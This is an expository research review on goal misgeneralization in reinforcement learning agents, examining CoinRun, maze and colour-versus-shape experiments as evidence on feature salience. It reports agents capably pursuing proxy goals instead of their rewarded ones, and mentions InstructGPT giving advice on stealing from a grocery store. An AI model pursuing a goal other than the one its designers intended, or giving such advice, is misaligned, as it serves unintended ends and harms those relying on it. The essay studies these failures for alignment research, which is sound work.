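# Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch, read as a problem of feature salience

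## Background and the claim under test

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character runs from the left of a level, past obstacles and enemies, to a single coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play it on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and they rewarded the network only for touching the coin. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network still cleared the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

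In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The reward in CoinRun contained no mistake, but it never separated the coin from the end of the level, and something about the network led it to pursue the end. One reading is that the end of the level was more salient, meaning that this particular learner came to rely on it more readily for reasons other than how well it predicted reward. If this reading holds in general, it matters outside platform games for agents that acquire difficult skills without learning human concepts from human data.

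### How an agent learns from scratch

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, step by step, and receives rewards, which are numbers that score what has just happened. The rule by which it picks an action from what it observes is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

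Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Langosco's team set γ to 0.999, so a coin reached after 50 steps counts for about 95% of its full reward and one reached after 500 steps for about 61%. The coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, and touching it ends the level. Training therefore conveys the designers' goal only through a single reward, which the agent receives at most once per attempt.

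A from-scratch agent starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and learns only from its own experience and reward. The CoinRun agent sees a small grid of coloured pixels. It gets no labelled pictures of coins or walls, and it learns to make distinctions among the pixels only because they help it earn or predict reward. Most well-known AI systems instead begin with pretraining, a long first phase of training on a large body of data, often human-made text or images, which gives the network reusable representations before it is given a task.

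The CoinRun agent has an actor and a critic on top of a shared image-processing network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return to expect from the current situation, and training makes an action more likely when things turn out better than the critic estimated. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the training method, known as PPO. It alternates between collecting a batch of experience and making several rounds of updates on it, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change the policy too far at once. Because the actor learns through the critic's estimates, a wrong goal can enter through either part, and Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic of their CoinRun agent had learned different wrong goals.

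Their version of the game comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to stop agents from succeeding by memorizing levels. A program generates each level, varying the layout, artwork and object positions. When Cobbe's team trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels instead, the agents became competent at the first several, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that generalized. With random levels, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they performed as well on unseen levels as in training. Langosco's team used 100,000, so memorized routes are unlikely to explain their agent's behavior.

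However, this kind of variety covers only what the generator varies. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun as a test of generalization. In the original version, the character always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right, in both training and test levels. An agent that ignored the coin could therefore do as well on the test as one that sought it.

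### Goal misgeneralization, lost skill and bad rewards

The intended goal is the goal expressed by the designer's reward, such as reaching the coin. A proxy is a different goal or feature that coincides with the intended goal during training, such as the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward.

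An agent can also fail in a changed environment by losing its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both this failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent. The agent earned reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent misgeneralized its goal. It skilfully followed the bot around the course and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included those penalties, and it earned less reward than it would have by moving at random.

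Goal misgeneralization can be distinguished from a badly written reward by the agent's score. An agent that exploits a flaw in its reward scores well on the reward as written while doing something its designers dislike, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly even though its reward was correct.

None of this requires the network to contain anything like a goal. Shah and colleagues say so explicitly, and Langosco's formal test also concerns behaviour. It checks whether an agent's path is more probable if something is pursuing a goal than if a fixed rule is merely turning observations into actions. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. This requirement complicates a salience account, because an agent that never learned to register coins might be unable to seek them. Shah and colleagues provisionally count an agent as capable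 if a little further training would produce the behaviour quickly compared with learning it from scratch.

### The argument in five steps

The salience reading turns results like CoinRun into a general argument:

1. The training signal fits more than one goal.
2. Where the signal does not decide between them, the learner's own biases do.
3. Those biases favour the goal whose features are most salient to the learner.
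4. Pretraining on human data makes human concepts salient, so that even a poor signal can pick them out.
5. An agent without such pretraining, under weak supervision, will therefore tend to learn something other than the intended goal.

The steps need different kinds of evidence, and they are far from equally secure.

The first concerns how goals compare across the training levels, and it can be proved. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than a set amount C. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that is optimal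 for the proxy on every level loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce this policy, and in a deployment where a share β of levels are distinguishing, its expected loss can exceed βC. If ε is 1%, for example, displacing the coin in one of every hundred training levels would not be enough to rule the proxy out.

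The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible, but it deliberately leaves out the learner's biases, so it gives no reason to expect an agent to learn the proxy rather than the intended goal. In the model that Shah and colleagues use, two settings of a network's weights perform equally well in training and differently afterwards, and which one training produces depends on inductive biases and chance. Inductive biases are the tendencies of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others when the data allow several. Repeated training runs can separate bias from chance. If some runs from different random starting weights produced agents that pursued the coin and others produced agents that pursued the end of the level, chance would determine the outcome, but Langosco's team report that the behaviour was consistent across runs. Apart from this question of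 bias or chance, the second step is close to a truism, because something else must determine which goal the agent learns if the training signal does not.

The third step is the main part of the claim. Behavioural tests like CoinRun cannot establish it alone, because they show which goal the agent learned but not why. It requires experiments that make a learner choose between features whose salience has been measured or set, and theory that explains why gradient-based learning should favour one of them. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn for either of two reasons: the proxy may rest on features that suit the network's biases, or it may be denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often than the reward. Density competes with salience as an explanation. An agent that must collect keys to open chests may learn to hoard keys because it encounters them often, regardless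 of how they look. A reinforcement learning result can therefore be good evidence for the second step without settling the third.

The relevant evidence for the fourth step compares learners with more and less pretraining and examines what their networks represent. The best-known statement of this step comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models usually ended up more accurate than their supervisors. They proposed that a strong pretrained model already has good representations of the task, so the supervisor only needs to elicit what is there. This explanation is plausible, but the strong models in their main experiments were all pretrained, so the results cannot isolate what pretraining contributed.

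The fifth step is a prediction, which could be tested directly by training a from-scratch agent and a pretrained one under the same fallible supervisor and comparing the goals they learn. Burns and colleagues make a similar conjecture, that abilities a model acquires through reinforcement learning, without having observed them in human data, may be harder to elicit. The question has some practical urgency because some companies want to build very capable agents without human data. This step uses the word "tend" because a from-scratch agent's biases could happen to favour the intended goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have learned the right goal if its designer had wanted a character that runs to the right.

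### Two meanings of a weak signal

The argument moves from CoinRun to weak supervision, but the training signal is weak in a different sense in each case. CoinRun's reward was always correct, but it underdetermined the goal because seeking the coin and heading for the wall called for the same behaviour in every training level. In Burns's experiments, some of the labels are wrong because the model that produced them is less capable than the model that learns from them.

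When the training signal underdetermines the goal, the intended goal fits it as well as any other. In CoinRun, an agent that always sought the coin would have earned all the available reward, so the learner's bias only had to decide between goals that fit equally well. When the supervision contains errors, a model that reproduces the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, fits them better than a model that gives the right answers. Burns and colleagues observe that with unlimited data, a strong model trained in the simplest way should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly. A bias toward the right answers therefore has to be strong enough to outweigh the difference in fit.

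The two problems also have different remedies. Adding correctly rewarded levels that distinguish between the possible goals would repair a reward signal that fits more than one goal. When the supervision is wrong, the data may already include such cases with the wrong labels, and more labels from the same supervisor could entrench the error.

So the move from CoinRun to weakly supervised agents is an inference that needs its own support. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) provide some in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They found that networks can rely on a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better, which is the sort of override the inference requires. But their networks were classifying synthetic data and images, so the results don't establish that the same holds for an agent that learns from reward, or that the bias would be strong enough to outweigh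 a supervisor's systematic mistakes.

The two kinds of weakness can occur together. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, but they acknowledge that rewards may go wrong in just such corner cases. Shah and colleagues describe a real example that is hard to classify, and they leave its cause open. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model tuned to human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful requests, in which case "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" fitted the feedback about equally well. Or perhaps the people who ranked its answers, who were instructed to put helpfulness first, preferred answers like that one.

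### Measuring salience before the outcome

Salience explains nothing if the only evidence for it is the result it is supposed to explain. It is circular to conclude that the end of the level was more salient because the agent ran there, and then to say that the agent ran there because the end was more salient. Researchers have acknowledged this gap. Shah's team write that the idea of goal misgeneralization "does not predict in advance" which goal training will yield, and Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience among their open problems.

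To avoid circularity, a feature's salience must be measured independently of what the trained network does. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured it before training. They took image networks with random weights and fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a concept can be read from a network's frozen activations. Colour, shape and texture varied independently in the images, so a probe could not use one feature to predict another. Colour was the easiest feature to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images where two features each predicted the label perfectly. These networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, in line with the order from the untrained networks.

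Hermann and colleagues controlled salience directly. They generated data from two hidden features and separately varied each feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, their term for how easily a network can extract it. In one condition, one feature matched the label 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the second was amplified to 64 times the strength of the first. The networks relied on the weaker predictor more than an optimal classifier would. The comparison with an optimal classifier matters because it too would rely somewhat on both features when they are correlated.

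*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a misleading feature rose with the feature's correlation with the true label, so a measure of salience can partly reflect predictivity unless the experimenter holds predictivity fixed. It also reports that when several misleading features compete, the measure can miss one that the network learns late. In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level were perfectly correlated, so measuring the trained agent cannot establish which was more salient before training. A fair test would probe the network before training, or change the coin's size or colour while keeping the reward the same. Even then, reinforcement learning differs from image classification because the policy determines which images the network receives, and a feature that was faint at the start may become prominent as the agent gets further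 into the level.

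## Agents that reach the wrong target when the coin or cheese is moved

The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization measured only behaviour. Researchers trained an agent with a correct reward, then moved the rewarded object or changed the mix of objects, and recorded where the agent went. Koch, Langosco and colleagues first reported such experiments in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using three games adapted from Procgen: CoinRun, Maze, and Keys and Chests. Their 2022 paper is a version of the same work with more measurements.

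### CoinRun with a displaced coin

A CoinRun level is over when the character hits an obstacle and dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. For the test, Langosco's team put the coin at a random place the agent could reach, and the agent usually ran past it to the far end of the level.

The attempt does not end when the agent misses the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and their *CoinRun* shows it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. In *coinrun videos*, a page of recordings from Shah's team, attempts run until the time limit and end without reward. An agent that was seeking the coin and had overshot it would have had time to turn back.

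Measuring how completely the agent ignores the coin is harder. An agent running to the right will touch some coins just because they lie in its path, so the share of coins it collects means little without a baseline. The natural baseline is an agent that runs just as well but cannot see the coin. If the trained agent misses as many coins as the baseline would, seeing the coin has no effect on where it goes.

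Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than the invisible-coin baseline, so the agents may have been weakly attracted to it. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with ten random seeds and 1,000 test episodes, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin in the test levels was visible or invisible. Armstrong's team tested an agent on 50,000 levels, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Their baseline, which switched randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, collected it in 55.50%.

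With that many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be sampling noise. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent collects more coins because it survives better. It has learned to avoid monsters and lava and to keep from getting stuck, so it gets further and passes more coins. This is plausible, since their baseline has none of those skills, but the same difference in skill makes it hard to tell how much of the gap, if any, comes from seeing the coin. The gap also shouldn't be judged against a ceiling of 100%. Even an agent that the same team retrained to seek coins, by a method called ACE, collected only 71.70%, so the usable range above the baseline is about 16 points. Shah's comparison is cleaner because the same agent plays with and without a visible coin, and it suggests little or no attraction to the coin. Langosco's small difference remains unexplained.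 It also comes from an invisible-coin comparison, so better survival is a less obvious explanation for it.

### How few displaced coins were enough

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. They counted attempts in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end without the coin, so that a loss of skill would not be mistaken for a wrong goal. As the share of randomly placed coins rose, agents reached the end without the coin less often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in this game. They add that Langosco's team tested no smaller share above zero, so the threshold could be lower.

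An agent that heads for the end of the level still collects many randomly placed coins because they lie in its way. If it collects about 59% of them, as Armstrong's did, then displacing the coin in 2% of levels makes it miss the reward in only about 0.8% of levels. But an attempt that misses the coin can last the full 1,000 steps, twenty times as long as a successful run of 50 steps, so levels with displaced coins may make up much more than 2% of the agent's experience.

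Either way, fairly little contrary evidence was enough to overcome the network's bias toward the end of the level. The argument about erroneous supervision requires a bias strong enough to override the training signal, and this result is not evidence of one.

Shah's replication varied how far from the end the coin could be, rather than how often it was displaced. The program chose the coin's horizontal position in steps of 10% of the level's length and dropped the coin there until it landed on something solid. One agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level, which allows only three positions, including the end itself. In the test levels it collected coins wherever they appeared, even far outside that range. It therefore cannot simply have learned to search a wider strip near the wall, and small displacements in training were enough to make it respond to the coin itself.

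The replication also makes it less likely that the original failure was specific to one training setup. Langosco's team used PPO and a network with no memory of earlier steps. Shah's team used V-MPO, another method of training a policy, and a network with memory. Their agent also ran to the end when the coin had always been there in training. They chose the best-scoring version of the network from each run, so poor training is also an unlikely explanation.

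### Cheese in the corner

In the Maze experiment, the agent has to find a piece of cheese in a program-generated maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Koch and colleagues put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

A maze shows the agent's choice more clearly than CoinRun. These mazes have no loops, so any two squares are connected by only one direct route. Where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the agent has to take one or the other, and it cannot pick up the cheese by accident on its way to the corner.

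Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region around the corner, and trained 15 agents with regions from 1 to 15 squares across. The region's location stopped serving as a proxy only when the region was large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested these networks on mazes where they had to choose between the corner and the cheese, and reports a more gradual change than "ignores the cheese" suggests. The networks trained with regions one or two squares across did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 area in the corner. The network trained with a 5-by-5 region reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region. In the other mazes, it went to the corner or reached neither.

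Whether the network reached the cheese depended on the maze's layout. Using three distances, Mini's team could predict this with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner or from the square where the two routes parted. Straight-line distance from that square improved the prediction even after accounting for the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how quickly an agent can collect its reward. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that cheese attracts the network when it is visually close. That would be a kind of salience, but the evidence is weak. Dropping straight-line distance reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and it had little or no effect in several of the networks trained with other cheese regions.

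The corner's effect was much more consistent. In all 13 networks trained with regions from 3 to 15 squares across, the agent was less likely to go to the cheese when it was further from the corner. This was true even of the network trained with cheese placed anywhere in a 15-by-15 region of a 25-by-25 grid.

Spreading the coins over a fifth of the level corrected the CoinRun agent, but location continued to influence the maze agent, probably because relying on it lost that agent very little reward. If the cheese is always near the corner, an agent can head for the corner first, look for the cheese when it is close, and lose only a few steps. At the discount factor that Langosco's team used, ten wasted steps reduce the reward by about 1%. A CoinRun agent that passes the coin and stays at the wall loses the entire reward. The size of the region is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the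 network prefers positions to objects, because it also reflects how much reward that preference loses.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the corner task as a simpler grid world and varied the share of training levels that distinguished pursuing the cheese from going to the corner. In most of these levels, the cheese was away from the corner. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the agent reliably pursued the cheese only when the share was about 10% or more. Below that, agents scored well on the proxy goal and badly on the intended one, so they could still navigate the maze. A 2% share was enough in CoinRun, but evidently it is not enough in every environment.

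### Keys, chests and shields

In Keys and Chests, the proxy never matched the intended goal perfectly. The agent gathers keys in a maze, uses up one key for each chest it opens, and earns reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Koch and colleagues found that in the test levels the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although only half the keys could be of any use and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

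The training reward explains much of this behaviour. When keys are scarce, each one lets the agent open another chest, so finding a key is a good predictor of reward. Langosco and colleagues cite density as one reason the agent learned to pursue keys. But an agent that chases the pictures of keys in its inventory is responding to how a key looks, even where it cannot reach one, so a general preference for position over appearance cannot explain the behaviour in all three games.

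Shah and colleagues report a similar case in a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost a point when a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the encounter destroyed the monster and used up the shield. Picking up a shield earned nothing. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

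The shield collector switched only partly to the wrong goal. It took more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but still took some apples. Shah's team describe a range of goals that fit the short episodes, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them, and place this agent somewhere in the middle. Its behavior, like that of the maze networks that sometimes go for the cheese, suggests that training can leave an agent with a mixture of the intended goal and a proxy. A salience account would then have to predict how much weight each receives as well as which is stronger.

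In their version of Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues again needed about 10% distinguishing levels. Their ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and nearly all of their distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The threshold was no higher than for the cheese in the corner, but in this game keys alone never earned anything, so there was some evidence against the proxy from the start.

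### Simpler, denser or never seen

For CoinRun and the corner maze, Koch and colleagues proposed that the agents learned to head for a position rather than an object because this allows a simpler policy. An agent that always moves right and dodges obstacles does not need to find the coin. In a later test, the agent could pass through the end wall and kept going right, which fits this idea. The explanation is less obvious in the maze, where the agent has to find a route to the corner just as it would to the cheese. Heading for the corner is simpler only because the destination never changes.

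If simplicity is the explanation, the proxy in CoinRun may not be a feature, since "move right" may be closer to a habit of action than to something the network detects in the image. Salience could be defined broadly enough to include such a habit, but it would then mean little more than simplicity. Simplicity and salience lead to different predictions when both candidate goals are objects that the agent must find. Neither object then has a fixed location, so only a difference in how readily the network detects them could favour one over the other.

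Abdel Sadek's team ran a task of this sort, in which the cheese sat on a dish during most of training and the dish was the proxy. Ordinary training needed only about 1% distinguishing levels to produce an agent that pursued the cheese, a tenth of what the corner task needed. This would be expected if networks are more strongly biased towards a fixed place than towards an arbitrary object. The comparison is not exact, because the agent may lose different amounts of reward when each proxy fails. The agents received a stack of yes-or-no grids instead of coloured pixels, so the cheese was probably easy to pick out, but the preference for the corner was still hard to train away. Difficulty in seeing the cheese is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason that agents go to the corner.

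A different explanation is that the CoinRun agent never had to detect the coin, because running to the end earned the full reward whether or not the network could tell a coin from the background. Trinh and Nguyen (2024) studied PPO agents in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, and their findings suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent learned one successful behaviour without two features ever competing to guide it.

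This account also fits the effect of displacing a small share of the coins during training. An agent that doesn't notice the displaced coins loses reward, so training favors learning to detect them. However, the account leaves open whether the agent trained with fixed coins was capable of seeking coins, as Shah's definition of goal misgeneralization requires. To find out, researchers could take an agent that had finished training with fixed coins and measure how quickly it learned to fetch displaced ones. The 2% and 20% experiments do not answer this, because those agents encountered displaced coins throughout training.

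Density, the explanation for the keys, could also contribute in CoinRun, because an agent can detect progress to the right at almost every step, while the coin affects its reward only once. All three explanations predict that the agent will run to the wall, so moving the coin in the test levels cannot distinguish them. Making the coin larger or brighter in training would distinguish salience from the other two. If salience is the cause, the agent should become more likely to follow a displaced coin. The coin's appearance should matter much less if the agent runs right because that is the simplest policy or because progress is constantly informative.

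The experiments do establish that a systematic bias determined which target the agents pursued. Shah and colleagues' average over ten seeds agrees with the consistent runs that Langosco and colleagues reported. But a new seed changes only the starting weights and the random events of training. The architecture, input format and game layout stay the same, and the bias could come from any of them. The experiments are also weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because researchers built these games to produce them. Shah and colleagues make the same point about many of their own examples.

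A more direct test of salience has to remove position as a cue and make the agent choose between two visible features. Langosco's team tried this in a maze where the goal was a yellow gem placed at random. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) did it systematically with goals that varied in colour and shape.

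## Experiments that make agents choose between two features of their goal

Experimenters can set two visible features against each other by training an agent to reach an object that has both, then offering it two objects that have one each. For example, an agent trained to reach a yellow line might be tested with a yellow gem and a red line. The training reward fits "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" equally well. Because the training object appears in random places and always has both features, neither position nor density can explain which feature the agent follows.

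Langosco and colleagues ran this test in Maze with these objects. Their agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the designer wanted, since the agent would be right if the aim was to collect yellow things. Either way, it had learned a preference that its reward did not specify. The obvious salience explanation is that yellow is more salient to such a network than the shape of a line.

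### Colour channels and random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested that account on a much larger scale. They first found, using the original code, that the agent often couldn't see one of the objects. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, so a square of the largest maze is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An agent with no preference that went to the only object it could see, and otherwise reached one or the other at random, would get to the gem first in about 65% of mazes. The 89% is well above this, but it is weaker evidence of a preference than it would be if chance were 50%.

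Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. They drew lines and gems in pure colours, made every maze 5 by 5 squares, and removed dead ends so that an agent could always reach either object without stepping on the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on.

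An agent's preference was the share of 1,000 test mazes in which it reached one object before the other. An agent on its way to a line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so 80% counted as a full preference. Episode length showed whether the agents had kept their skill. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach a goal, compared with 96 for one moving at random.

The first 100 agents were trained with a yellow line as their goal, against patterned backgrounds. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, as Langosco's agent had, although several equally skilful agents had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. If the agents had simply preferred yellow to lines, changing the line from red to green should not have affected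 their choices.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives colour. Each image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so a network can find a yellow line in the red channel, the green channel or both. Suppose an agent looks for bright marks in the green channel. The yellow gem is bright there and the red line is not, so the agent goes to the gem and appears to choose by colour. When the choice is between the yellow gem and a green line, both are bright, and the agent can go to the one with the familiar shape, so it appears to choose by shape. An agent that relies on the red channel goes to the yellow gem in this second test, because the green line does not show up in that channel.

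To test this idea, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, where a red line does not show up in the green channel. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The more an agent preferred the green line to the red one, the more it tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). A good part of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from which channel each agent relied on, and this varied with the seed.

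Shape still had some influence. A yellow gem and a green line are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relies on this channel and consistently picks the line must be responding to its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, then had them choose between a white gem and a yellow line. Although the gem matched the training line's color in all three channels and the yellow line matched it in only two, just one agent strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly capable.

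### How much of the choice is arbitrary

Among experiments on reinforcement learning agents, these results are the most serious challenge to the salience reading. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents' choice of channel was arbitrary and led to the apparent preference for colour or shape. If so, the 89% figure does not show that colour is more salient than shape, though it seems to. A designer who trained a second agent with the same code and a new seed could get one with a different goal, and its training score would not reveal the change.

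A more careful version of the salience reading can explain much of this. On a black background, the red and green channels carry the same information about a yellow line, so neither should be more salient, and we would expect different seeds to favour different channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured the colours in the game's patterned backgrounds and found that some channels were brighter than others. They believe this is why the tests with red and green lines gave such different results. The two tests gave much more similar results on black backgrounds.

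This is what we would expect from a bias that shifts the odds but leaves the rest to chance. It is also one of the few cases in which researchers changed how an object looked against its surroundings, without changing the reward, and saw different preferences as a result. But they changed the backgrounds in both training and testing, so part of the difference may reflect how visible the objects were in the tests rather than what the agents had learned. They also proposed the explanation only after seeing the results.

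Still, the channel account is incomplete. Even in the comparison that should suit it best, it explains little more than half of the variation between agents. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, as if it had learned both the shape and the green component and gave more weight to the shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. About half the agents pursued each. The researchers had expected no split, because the training left only one channel to learn from, and they say they cannot explain the result. The green in the yellow line may have put some agents off. In other tests, agents trained on a red line seemed to avoid green and blue lines, which the researchers suggest may have looked like walls to them.

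Some of the 512 white-line agents behaved in rare or unique ways. One performed worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, although it readily pursued purple lines. Two did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, so they seemed to ignore the blue channel. Another had no colour preference at all and was highly capable in every test. Salience might explain what most agents do, but it doesn't explain why one agent in 500 does something else. Knowing how similar agents tend to behave is therefore only limited help in predicting what a particular agent will pursue.

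"Preference" may also be the wrong word for some of these choices. An agent that uses only the green channel cannot see a pure red line on black, so when it goes to the yellow gem, it is going to the only object it can detect in the maze. The CoinRun agent may likewise never have detected the coin. A broad definition of salience covers both cases, but neither shows a network detecting two features and favouring one.

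People would describe the goal in this experiment by its colour or shape, but many agents seem to have relied on brightness in one channel. A list of candidate goals written in human terms would have left out the one that best explains their behaviour.

### Twelve objects and a ranking of features

Brown and Young used many more combinations of features, but only one seed for each. Their agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The goal was one of 12 objects, each a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Each agent was a small convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, trained from random weights for 3 million steps with PPO.

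Brown and Young first trained twelve agents to reach one object each. They then copied every agent and trained each copy on a second goal, one of the eight red and black objects. They left out blue objects because blue, like red, is a single colour channel and should behave the same way. This produced 96 agents trained on two goals, or 108 including the original twelve. They trained another 190 with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward, bringing the total to 298. The findings below on colour, shape and training order come from the 108 agents trained without distractors.

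The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each pair was a separate test environment. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They turned these counts into scores with the Elo system, which is best known from chess ratings. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent picks A over B is

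P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Reaching neither object counts as another competitor with a score fixed at zero, so the agent is more likely to leave an object with a negative score alone than to pursue it. To score a feature such as red, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects that had it.

Such scores are only meaningful if an agent's choices are consistent. If it favoured A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of scores could describe its preferences. Nothing in training prevents such a cycle, because the agent never had to choose between two rewarded objects. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding those in which the two rates differed by less than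 10 percentage points. So the agents had fairly consistent rankings of objects, including many that they had never seen in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise mention only one agent with a circular preference, which was slight enough that they attributed it to noise.

Among the 12 agents with a single goal, shape generally influenced behaviour more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest. Black was also the colour of the walls, and agents that had trained on black objects chose by shape instead. However, whether an agent favoured red over shape seems to have depended on the shape red was paired with in training. The agent that trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent that trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Training on one feature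 could also raise or lower the score of a feature that the goal did not have, an effect Brown and Young call feature confusion.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young found that agents trained on two goals in succession kept preferences for features of the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour came to value crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. To check that this was general, they took agents whose first goal had a feature that the second lacked, and compared them with agents whose histories differed only in having another feature in its place. The feature scored much higher when it had been part of the first goal.

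Earlier training could also block new preferences. When an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger. It came to value crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did, even though the cross was the most salient feature in the experiment. Across the agents trained in two stages, the preference for a feature that both goals shared grew stronger, and the preference for the second goal's other feature grew much less than it would have without the overlap.

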